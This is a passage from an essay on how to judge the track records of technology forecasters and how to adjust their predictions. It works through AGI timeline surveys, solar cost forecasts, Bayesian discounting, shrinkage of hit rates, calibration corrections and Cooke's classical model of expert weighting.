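The predicted date for human-level AI no longer moves a year later every year, as it would if human-level AI always seemed 25 years away. In the AI Impacts surveys it became earlier, and Sarma and colleagues found a shift in the same direction in prediction markets and models based on computing power. The new dates could still be wrong, since everyone could be overreacting to the same impressive models.

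Stuart Armstrong and Kaj Sotala analyzed 95 AI predictions in 2012, and Sarma and colleagues cite their analysis as a warning. Over a third of the predictions put human-level AI 15 to 25 years ahead, which is probably the source of much of the belief about 25 years. Armstrong and Sotala also reported that experts' predictions looked no different from those of non-experts.

That second finding was a mistake. Katja Grace of AI Impacts noticed that the published data had no column for who was an expert. Armstrong and Sotala had apparently used a column for how each prediction was justified, in which "expert authority" was one category. A non-expert who relied on experts' opinions could therefore count as an expert, and an expert who gave a detailed argument could count as a non-expert. Armstrong and Sotala agreed that this was an error.

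When AI Impacts sorted the forecasters again by occupation, researchers who worked specifically on AGI expected it considerably sooner than other AI researchers did. Müller and Bostrom's survey has a similar gap, with a median of 2040 among people at AGI conferences and 2050 among the most-cited AI researchers. Nobody can yet say which group's dates are better, but Wise found that knowledge of the specific field made no difference to the accuracy of predictions made between 1890 and 1940.

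AI Impacts also found that survey respondents gave dates about a decade later than people who volunteered predictions in public. A reader who hears only the public predictions will think the field is more optimistic than it is.

### Solar power and experts who were too cautious

Forecasts of the cost of solar power erred in the opposite direction. Rupert Way and colleagues (2022), in *Empirically Grounded Technology Forecasts and the Energy Transition*, collected 2,905 projections from the large models that climate researchers use. The average projection was for the cost of solar systems to fall by 2.6% a year between 2010 and 2020, and no projection was above 6%. Costs actually fell by about 15% a year, which adds up to about 80% over the decade, compared with 23% under the average projection.

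Jing Meng and colleagues (2021), in *Comparing expert elicitation and model-based probabilistic technology cost forecasts for the energy transition*, tested experts against much simpler models. For six energy technologies, they compared the ranges that experts had given for future costs with ranges from two formulas that used only the data available at the time. One formula assumes that costs fall by a constant percentage every year. The other is Wright's law, which assumes that they fall by a constant percentage each time total production doubles:

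cost = starting cost × (1 − L)^d

If cost falls by a fraction L each time production doubles, then after d doublings it is (1 − L)ᵈ of its starting level. If L is 20% and production grows sixteenfold, or four doublings, the cost falls to 0.8⁴, or 41% of its starting level. A forecaster who knew the right value of L but expected only two doublings would have predicted 64%. So a forecaster who underestimates how many solar panels people will buy will also overestimate their price.

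The formulas' ranges contained or came close to the actual 2019 costs much more often than the experts' ranges did. Both methods still underestimated progress in almost every case. Meng and colleagues suspect that government policies and market changes sped up the whole energy sector, an effect that could not be fully predicted from expert judgment or past data.

This fits what Fye and colleagues found when they compared forecasting methods. In their sample, quantitative methods were more accurate than qualitative ones overall and were best at predicting *when* something would happen, while experts were best at predicting *whether* it would. Forecasters can extend a trend in the price of solar panels or the score on an AI benchmark, but a technology that doesn't exist yet has no such trend, so someone has to judge whether it will work at all.

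Experts can also be too optimistic about clean energy. The XPT's participants expected far more progress in green hydrogen and carbon capture than took place. One possible reason for the difference from solar is that factories make solar panels by the million, which gives manufacturers a lot of practice, while each carbon capture plant is a large construction project. AI software is more like solar panels in this respect, but data centres and power stations are more like carbon capture plants.

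### What the old forecasts leave out

Most of the forecasters gave no probabilities, so nobody can measure their calibration. Even the case against Kahn and Wiener depends on how one reads a remark in brackets. When a source said a technology was possible if research went well, Kott and Perconti sometimes rewrote the forecast as a plain statement that it would be available by 2020. This removed information about confidence and is unfair to a careful forecaster who expected some of the possibilities to fail.

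Muehlhauser adds that the forecasters had little reason to try hard. Even for the most prominent studies, he could find no sign that the people who made or paid for the forecasts ever checked them. Long-range forecasters also rarely competed on the same questions, so their accuracy could rarely be compared fairly. In one of the few studies with a natural benchmark, participants in 1981 predicted that nine developments in mental health care would happen within 30 years and that nine others would not. They were right about 13 of the 18, which someone tossing a coin would match or beat only about 5% of the time. However, an informed person making quick guesses in 1981 might have done much better than a coin.

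The forecasts that researchers can still find are also a selected sample. Publishers prefer interesting predictions to dull ones, and libraries keep books by people who stayed famous. Karnofsky reduces this problem by choosing the "Big Three" science fiction writers, but a writer whose ideas about the future soon looked silly may have been less likely to stay in that group. It is unclear whether this selection makes past forecasters look better or worse than they were, because people remember both striking successes and embarrassing failures.

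Graders who know what happened may also misjudge how hard a prediction was. Reading documents on a phone seems obvious to anyone who does it every day, and it takes effort to imagine how the idea sounded in 1964. Lehner and colleagues found no sign of hindsight bias when readers inferred probabilities from old intelligence documents, but those documents were usually about events within a few years, not everyday objects the readers had grown up with.

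Nearly all these studies grade only what people predicted. Kott and Perconti call it "just as serious" a failure when nobody predicts a technology, and they recommend studying such cases. A forecaster who predicted ten inventions that all appeared would score 100% even if the list omitted the century's most important invention.

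## How to turn a track record into a discount

When someone with a known record makes a new prediction, a reader has to decide how much to adjust it. This adjustment is called a discount here, although it can raise a forecast as well as lower it. The right method depends on what is wrong with the record. A source who makes the same claims regardless of the facts needs different treatment from one whose predicted dates are always too early.

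### Claims that a source would make anyway

Bayes' rule shows how far a claim should move a reader. It is simplest in odds, where a probability of 20% becomes 0.2/0.8, or 0.25:

odds after the claim = odds before × (chance of the claim if true / chance of the claim if false)

Suppose a reader thinks there is a 10% chance that a company has made a major breakthrough, and its chief executive then announces one. The reader also thinks the executive would announce a real breakthrough 95% of the time, and would claim one 80% of the time even if the company hadn't made one.

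1. The odds before the announcement are 0.1/0.9 = 0.111.
2. The announcement multiplies them by 0.95/0.8 = 1.19.
3. The new odds are 0.132, or a probability of 11.7%.

The announcement barely matters, because the executive would probably have made it whether or not it was true. Silence would matter more, multiplying the odds by 0.05/0.2 = 0.25 and cutting the probability from 10% to 2.7%. If the executive announced a breakthrough only 5% of the time when there was none, the same announcement would raise the probability from 10% to 68%.

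How much a source's claim should change a reader's estimate depends on both the source's hit rate and how likely the event seemed beforehand. If 20% of an executive's bold claims come true, and a reader would have given such events 10% without hearing the claims, then each claim multiplies the odds by about 2.25. If a pundit is right 80% of the time about things that everyone already thought 80% likely, the pundit's claims leave the odds unchanged. Many of Gary Marcus's safer predictions for 2025 were of this kind.

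Repeated claims are also easy to overcount. If five executives each make a claim that multiplies the odds by 1.5, together they multiply the odds by 1.5⁵, or about 7.6, but only if their reasons are independent. If all five are raising money and would say the same thing whether or not it was true, the fifth claim adds almost nothing. Any evidence they publish, such as a proof or a test result, deserves to be judged separately from their excitement about it.

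### Shrinking a short record

Suppose a forecaster has got two of eight predictions right. The obvious estimate of their hit rate is 25%. But an observed score is a mixture of skill and error, as Himmelstein and colleagues explain, and the usual remedy is to pull the estimate towards the average for similar forecasters:

estimated hit rate = (k × m + hits) / (k + n)

Here n is the number of predictions, m is the group's average hit rate and k is the weight given to that average, measured in predictions. If m is 40% and k is 10, the estimate for a forecaster who got two of eight predictions right is (4 + 2) / (10 + 8), or 33%. It is as if the forecaster had made ten extra predictions and got four right. Statisticians call this a beta-binomial calculation, because a beta distribution describes how true hit rates vary within the group.

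The right k depends on that variation. If similar forecasters really are similar, the group average is worth a lot.

| k | True hit rates of about two-thirds of the group | Estimate after 2 hits in 8 | Estimate after 20 hits in 80 |
|---|---|---|---|
| 4 | 18% to 62% | 30% | 26% |
| 10 | 25% to 55% | 33% | 27% |
| 40 | 32% to 48% | 38% | 30% |

The choice of k matters much less with 80 predictions than with eight, where even the estimate of 33% has an 80% range of about 20% to 48%.

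A good group average can be hard to find. AI Forecast Ledger's *Every AI forecast, graded against reality* (2026) tracks prominent AI predictions, but by September only five had settled, with one hit. If we start with no opinion about the true rate (k = 2 and m = 50%), one hit in five gives an estimate of 29%, with an 80% range of 9% to 51%. That range is far too wide to base anyone's discount on. In addition, one of the four misses, Dario Amodei's forecast about code, came true late at Anthropic.

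Fame isn't a good way to choose the group either. In an article for Resources, the risk researcher Roger Cooke writes that good forecasting doesn't correlate with citations or status. Himmelstein and colleagues found that intelligence tests helped identify good forecasters when there were few results, and that past accuracy became the better guide as results accumulated.

The predictions in a record should also be of similar difficulty. *Scoring rules and performance, new analysis of expert judgment data* (Nane and Cooke, 2024) examined where the true answers fell within experts' probability ranges. In a study of ice sheets, differences between questions explained 55% of the variation in where they fell, and differences between experts' averages explained less than 2%. Someone who appears to be a poor forecaster may therefore have had hard questions. But the 2% understates how much experts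 differ, because an overconfident expert whose answers are too high half the time and too low the other half has the same average as a well-calibrated one.

### Correcting probabilities and dates

If a source gives probabilities, a reader can correct them with a line fitted to the source's past results:

ln(q / (1 − q)) = a + b × ln(p / (1 − p))

Here p is the stated probability and q the corrected one. Working with the logarithm of the odds keeps q between 0 and 1. A value of b below 1 corrects overconfidence by pulling every forecast towards 50%. A negative a corrects a tendency to overestimate probabilities.

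Ben and Cleo, the invented forecasters from the start, each need one correction. Ben's 90% forecasts came true 60% of the time and his 10% forecasts came true 40% of the time, so a is 0 and b is 0.18. Cleo said 50% every time, and the events happened 20% of the time, so a is −1.39. Because she used only one probability, nobody can estimate b from her record, and the table uses an assumed value of 1.

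| Stated probability | Ben, corrected | Cleo, corrected |
|---|---|---|
| 10% | 40% | 3% |
| 50% | 50% | 20% |
| 80% | 56% | 50% |
| 90% | 60% | 69% |
| 99% | 70% | 96% |

Each of these corrections rests on ten forecasts, so they are too drastic, and the line needs shrinking just as a hit rate does. Moving the line halfway back to no correction would turn Ben's 90% into 79%. Lehner and colleagues graded a larger sample of forecasts from political documents. Events that the documents implied were about 90% likely happened 80% of the time. If the line for these forecasts passes through 50%, b is 0.63, and 99% becomes 95%.

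A line fitted to forecasts on one subject may not suit another. EconoTimes' *Study Finds Collective Forecasts Tracked Outcomes Across 12 Domains* (2026) describes an analysis of about a million resolved questions from four forecasting platforms. The forecasts generally matched how often events happened, but those in some highly consequential areas were systematically biased. A single line fitted to all the questions would hardly change the forecasts, so it would leave that bias in place.

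Dates need stretching instead. The AI Futures Project recommends writing down a detailed path, waiting, comparing it with events and then speeding up or slowing down the rest of the path:

corrected wait = stated wait / pace

At the 65% pace that the project measured for *AI 2027*, a two-year forecast becomes 2 / 0.65, or about 3.1 years. The project's other averages, from 58% to 84%, would make it between 2.4 and 3.4 years. Adjusting for the slower pace also lengthens the gaps between events. *AI 2027* fits the move from automated coding to superintelligence into 2027, but at a 65% pace it would last from late 2027 to mid-2029.

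Other sources need different paces. Todd found that over the past 18 months, a reader would have done well to assume that what AI company leaders expected in six months would take six to 18 months. That is a pace of 33% to 100%, so a two-year forecast would become two to six years, though the rule may not work for longer forecasts. Elon Musk's expected wait for self-driving cars fell by about one year for every five that passed, a pace of 20%, which would turn a two-year forecast into ten years.

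A reader should not correct a forecast twice for the same fault. Suppose a leader gives a 70% chance of some milestone within two years. Stretching the timeline to allow for progress at 65% of the forecast pace makes that a 70% chance within 3.1 years. If the chance is the same every month, this already lowers the probability for the original two years to 54%. Lowering it again because the leader's milestones keep missing their dates would count the same delays twice.

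### Cooke's classical model

The methods so far adjust one source at a time. Cooke's classical model weights the members of a panel. Analysts have used it for nuclear safety, volcanic eruptions and the melting of ice sheets, where there is rarely enough data to do without experts. To set the weights, they test the experts on *seed questions*, whose answers the analysts know or will soon learn but the experts don't.

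1. For each of about ten seed questions, every expert gives a low, middle and high value. The expert should think there is a 5% chance that the truth is below the low value, a 50% chance that it is below the middle one and a 95% chance that it is below the high one.
2. The analyst counts how many answers fall into each of the four resulting bins. For a calibrated expert the expected shares are 5%, 45%, 45% and 5%.
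3. The calibration score, C, is roughly the probability that a calibrated expert would do at least this badly by chance.
4. The information score, I, is higher for narrower ranges.
5. The expert's weight is proportional to C × I, or zero if C is below a cutoff. The analyst picks the cutoff that gives the combined forecast the best score on the seed questions.

Calleo (2026), in *Calibration scoring under dependent seed variables in Cooke's Classical Model*, gives the formula behind the third step:

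T = 2N × Σ s × ln(s / p)

N is the number of seed questions, s is the share of answers that fell into a bin and p is the share that should have. The sum covers all four bins. C is the chance that a chi-squared variable with three degrees of freedom exceeds T.

In an invented example, Jonas and Kim each answer ten seed questions. Jonas's bin counts are 1, 4, 4 and 1, which gives T = 0.89 and C = 0.83. Kim is overconfident, and the truth falls outside Kim's ranges six times out of ten. Kim's bin counts are 3, 2, 2 and 3, which gives T = 15.0 and C = 0.0018. Even if Kim's ranges are narrow enough to double Jonas's information score, Jonas gets 99.6% of the weight.

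Real panels can be even more lopsided. *Cross validation for the classical model of structured expert judgment* (Colson and Cooke, 2017) found that in a typical study among 33, the best expert's calibration score was about 890,000 times the worst's. *Expert elicitation using the classical model to validate experts*, also by Colson and Cooke, reports that fewer than a third of the individual experts in those studies were statistically accurate.

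The combined forecast is a weighted average of the experts' probabilities, not of their dates or amounts. If one expert is nearly sure that AGI will arrive between 2027 and 2029 and another that it will arrive between 2045 and 2047, averaging the ends of their ranges gives 2036 to 2038, a period that both have almost ruled out. Averaging the probabilities keeps both possibilities. Averages of single best guesses are also unreliable. *Wisdom/Madness of Crowds and Perils of Point Forecasts* (Cooke, 2026) finds that experts make so many extreme errors that adding more experts may not stabilize the average.

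### Do the weights beat a simple average?

The early evidence for Cooke's weights was weaker than it looked. *Expert Elicitation and Data Noise Learning for Material Flow Analysis* (2022) reports that they scored higher than equal weights in 44 of 45 studies. But the comparison tested the weights on the same seed questions, and with the same formula, that had been used to set them.

Robert Clemen therefore removed one seed question at a time, recalculated the weights and tested them on the question he had removed. Cooke's weights did better in 9 of 14 studies, which could easily be chance. Two later analyses by Lin and Cheng, which covered more studies, reached different conclusions about whether the weights were significantly better.

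Cooke replied that this test is biased against his model, and his example is convincing. One expert gives a coin an 80% chance of heads and another gives it 20%. After equal numbers of heads and tails, they deserve equal weight, and together they give tails 50%. Removing one tail makes the first expert look four times as good, so the panel now gives tails only 32%. The test then scores the panel on the removed tail. Each removal shifts weight away from the expert who gave the removed result the higher probability.

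Colson and Cooke instead used 80% of the seed questions to set the weights and the rest to test them. Performance weights beat equal weights in 26 of 33 studies. *Expert forecasting with and without uncertainty quantification and weighting* (Cooke, Marti and Mazzuchi, 2020) extended the comparison to 49 studies and found that performance weights did better in 42, which would be extremely unlikely if the two methods were equally good.

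Performance weights won because they were much more informative, meaning that they gave narrower ranges. Their average calibration score on the test questions was 0.43, compared with 0.54 for equal weights. A perfect expert would average 0.5, so equal weights were slightly better calibrated, and someone who mainly fears overconfidence could reasonably prefer them.

For single best guesses, most of the gain came from combining the experts' full probability ranges instead of averaging their middle values. Averaging the middle values produced errors 1.46 times as large as combining the full ranges with equal weights, and 1.65 times as large as the best performance-weighted method. Moving from equal to performance weights therefore reduced the error by only about another 12%.

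Other critics doubt that ten seed questions can identify the good experts. *A Comparison of Prior Elicitation Aggregation using the Classical Method and SHELF* (2020) cites Bolger and Rowe, who calculated that detecting a difference of 0.1 in calibration would take 1,546 judgments. Cooke and colleagues partly answered this objection by shuffling experts' answers at random within each panel and finding that luck could not produce differences as large as the real ones. So experts do differ, and ten questions are enough to expose someone like Kim, but not to tell two fairly good experts apart.

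Calleo points out that the calibration score assumes the seed questions are independent. If one surprise affects several of them, a calibrated expert can miss them all at once. In Calleo's simulations, a test that should have rejected 5% of calibrated experts rejected up to 68%. In three real studies, 18 to 21 seed questions carried only as much information as 11 to 13 independent ones. The problem is worse for AI because questions about AI benchmarks are often linked in this way.

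Cooke invented the model and wrote or co-wrote most of the evidence for it, so tests by other people are valuable. *Uncertainty-Aware Trust Estimation for Multi-LLM Systems via Structured Expert Judgement* (2026) applied it to panels of language models. Equal weights did well when every model was strong but became fragile when unreliable models were added. For AI forecasts, this suggests removing or sharply downweighting people who fail badly on questions about the past year, and treating the rest about equally. That wouldn't show who is right about 2040, since short-run accuracy in the XPT had almost no link to views on long-run risk.

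### From a 1.5% base rate to 35%

A reader can also judge how much evidence a forecast requires by comparing it with a base rate. Nate Silver's rule that each level of the TRS is ten times rarer than the last implies about a 1.5% chance of a new level 9 technology in 15 years. The Forecasting Research Institute found that LEAP's experts gave AI a 35% chance of reaching level 9 or above by 2040.

- Odds at the base rate: 0.015 / 0.985 = 0.0152
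- Odds in the experts' forecast: 0.35 / 0.65 = 0.538
- Ratio: 0.538 / 0.0152 ≈ 35

Moving from the base rate to the experts' forecast requires evidence that is 35 times as likely if AI is heading for level 9 as if it isn't. Five independent facts, each twice as likely in the first case, would nearly be enough. So would 21 independent announcements like the chief executive's, but there are not 21 executives whose announcements are independent of one another. The required ratio falls to about 10 with a base rate of 5% and rises to 107 with a base rate of 0.5%.

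A factor of 35 is less extraordinary than it sounds, because the base rate is for an ordinary year, when nobody knows what the next great invention might be. In 2025 AI was already a strong candidate, and LEAP's experts gave it a 70% chance of reaching at least level 8. By Silver's rule, about one in ten technologies that reach level 8 also reach level 9, which makes AI's chance of reaching level 9 7%. AI's progress so far could plausibly justify the factor of about 5 needed to get from 1.5% to 7%. Justifying the remaining factor of about 7 requires reasons to think AI will outdo electricity, cars and the internet.

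AI's mathematical results are weaker evidence than they seem that AI is heading for level 9. In Aaronson and Barak's "Futurama" world, AI proves hard theorems and remains a tool, so a reader might think such proofs only 1.5 times as likely if AI is heading for level 9 as if it isn't. Signs that AI is speeding up its own development are more relevant, since electricity and cars did much less to improve themselves. Lifland, Halstead and colleagues (2026) report in *Q3.5 Timelines Update* that METR estimates Anthropic is progressing about twice as fast as it used to, and guesses that AI causes perhaps 80% of the acceleration. If such a speedup is three times as likely when AI is heading for level 9, the two pieces of evidence together multiply the odds by 4.5 and raise the probability from 7% to 25%.

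Evidence against level 9 counts too. If the slow spread of AI through ordinary work is half as likely in a world headed for level 9 as in one that isn't, the 25% falls to 14%. All these ratios are guesses, and another reader could defend different ones, but writing them down shows where two people disagree.

The experts gave their 35% in April and May 2026, before OpenAI's Navier–Stokes proof and METR's estimate, so neither could have influenced it. Anyone who agreed with them in May and was then surprised by these events should now give a higher figure.

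### Why one discount doesn't fit every forecast

Cutting every AI forecast by the same amount, on the assumption that people always exaggerate, would have made some forecasts much worse. Halving the LEAP experts' forecast of a 3.4-hour time horizon for the end of 2026 would have given 1.7 hours, which AI had passed before the survey closed. According to Todd, superforecasters and the public underestimated recent progress most, AI experts underestimated it less, and those who overestimated it were mostly company leaders. On capability tests, then, superforecasters' estimates probably need to go up and company leaders' dates need to move later.

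One source can need several discounts. Slowing the whole *AI 2027* timeline to 65% of its pace would have improved its forecast for software benchmarks. But it would also have moved the date for OpenAI reaching $18 billion in annualized revenue from the end of 2025 to about the middle of 2026, although OpenAI reached that figure on time. A forecast about how fast people will adopt robots or change their minds about AI also needs a separate track record.

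The same record can produce very different estimates depending on the comparison class. With k = 10, the shrunken estimate for the forecaster with two hits in eight is 19% if the right class is the long-range forecasts that came true 14% of the time, and 53% if it is the military forecasts that scored 76%.

Some people argue that no class of past cases fits AI. *The Weak Inside View*, a LessWrong post, prefers reasoning about causes to "surface" extrapolation when the causal account goes deeper and the balance of support is lopsided enough. On this view, past progress in computing depended on human thinking, which ran at a constant speed, so artificial minds that think much faster should speed it up. A commenter objected that it isn't clear whether the support is lopsided, or which side it favors. Every such argument has this problem, because people who expect a break with the past nearly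 always believe they have found a deeper cause. A reader can give the argument some weight by raising the probability of a break, without discarding the track record.

Trends sometimes change, and then an accurate track record misleads. Suppose someone forecasts a milestone in two years. After one year, progress has run at 65% of the predicted pace, so the remaining progress would take 1.35 years at the predicted pace, or another 2.1 years at the current one. If the current pace doubles to 130% of the prediction, the remaining progress takes just over a year. The milestone then arrives almost exactly on the original date, about a year earlier than a reader who applied the discount would have expected.

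Something like this may have happened to the AI Futures Project. At the start of 2026, it found that AI's contribution to software research was behind the scenario's pace. In its April update, it cut its estimates of the doubling time of METR's time horizon from 5.5 months to 4 or 4.5. By November, Lifland and colleagues calculated from METR's figures that the AI-driven speed-up was five months ahead of the scenario. They all now expect that during 2027 a company will prefer AI researchers alone to the best human researchers without AI. Daniel Kokotajlo, the most bullish of them, had previously put the chance of this happening before 2029 at 50%. They could be overreacting, and METR would not be surprised if the true speed-up were only 1.3-fold. But a discount calculated from their 2025 results would no longer fit the trend they are forecasting.

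Some decisions don't depend on the exact discount. Suppose a government could spend $1 billion on preparations that would prevent $100 billion of damage if AI reached level 10. Preparing is worthwhile if the probability is above 1%. LEAP's experts gave level 10 an 11% chance by 2040, and even if the government cut that to a fifth, 2.2%, it should still prepare. Sarma and colleagues make the same argument about a war over Taiwan, which planners prepare for even if they think it unlikely. They also suggest agreeing in advance on signs that should change the plan, such as AI completing several-week software projects without help.

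This reasoning can be abused, because anyone can justify any precaution by imagining a large enough disaster. The estimates of the damage and of how much the $1 billion would prevent need as much scrutiny as the probability. If the preparations would prevent only $10 billion of damage, the threshold rises to 10%, and the decision depends on whether to discount the experts' 11%.
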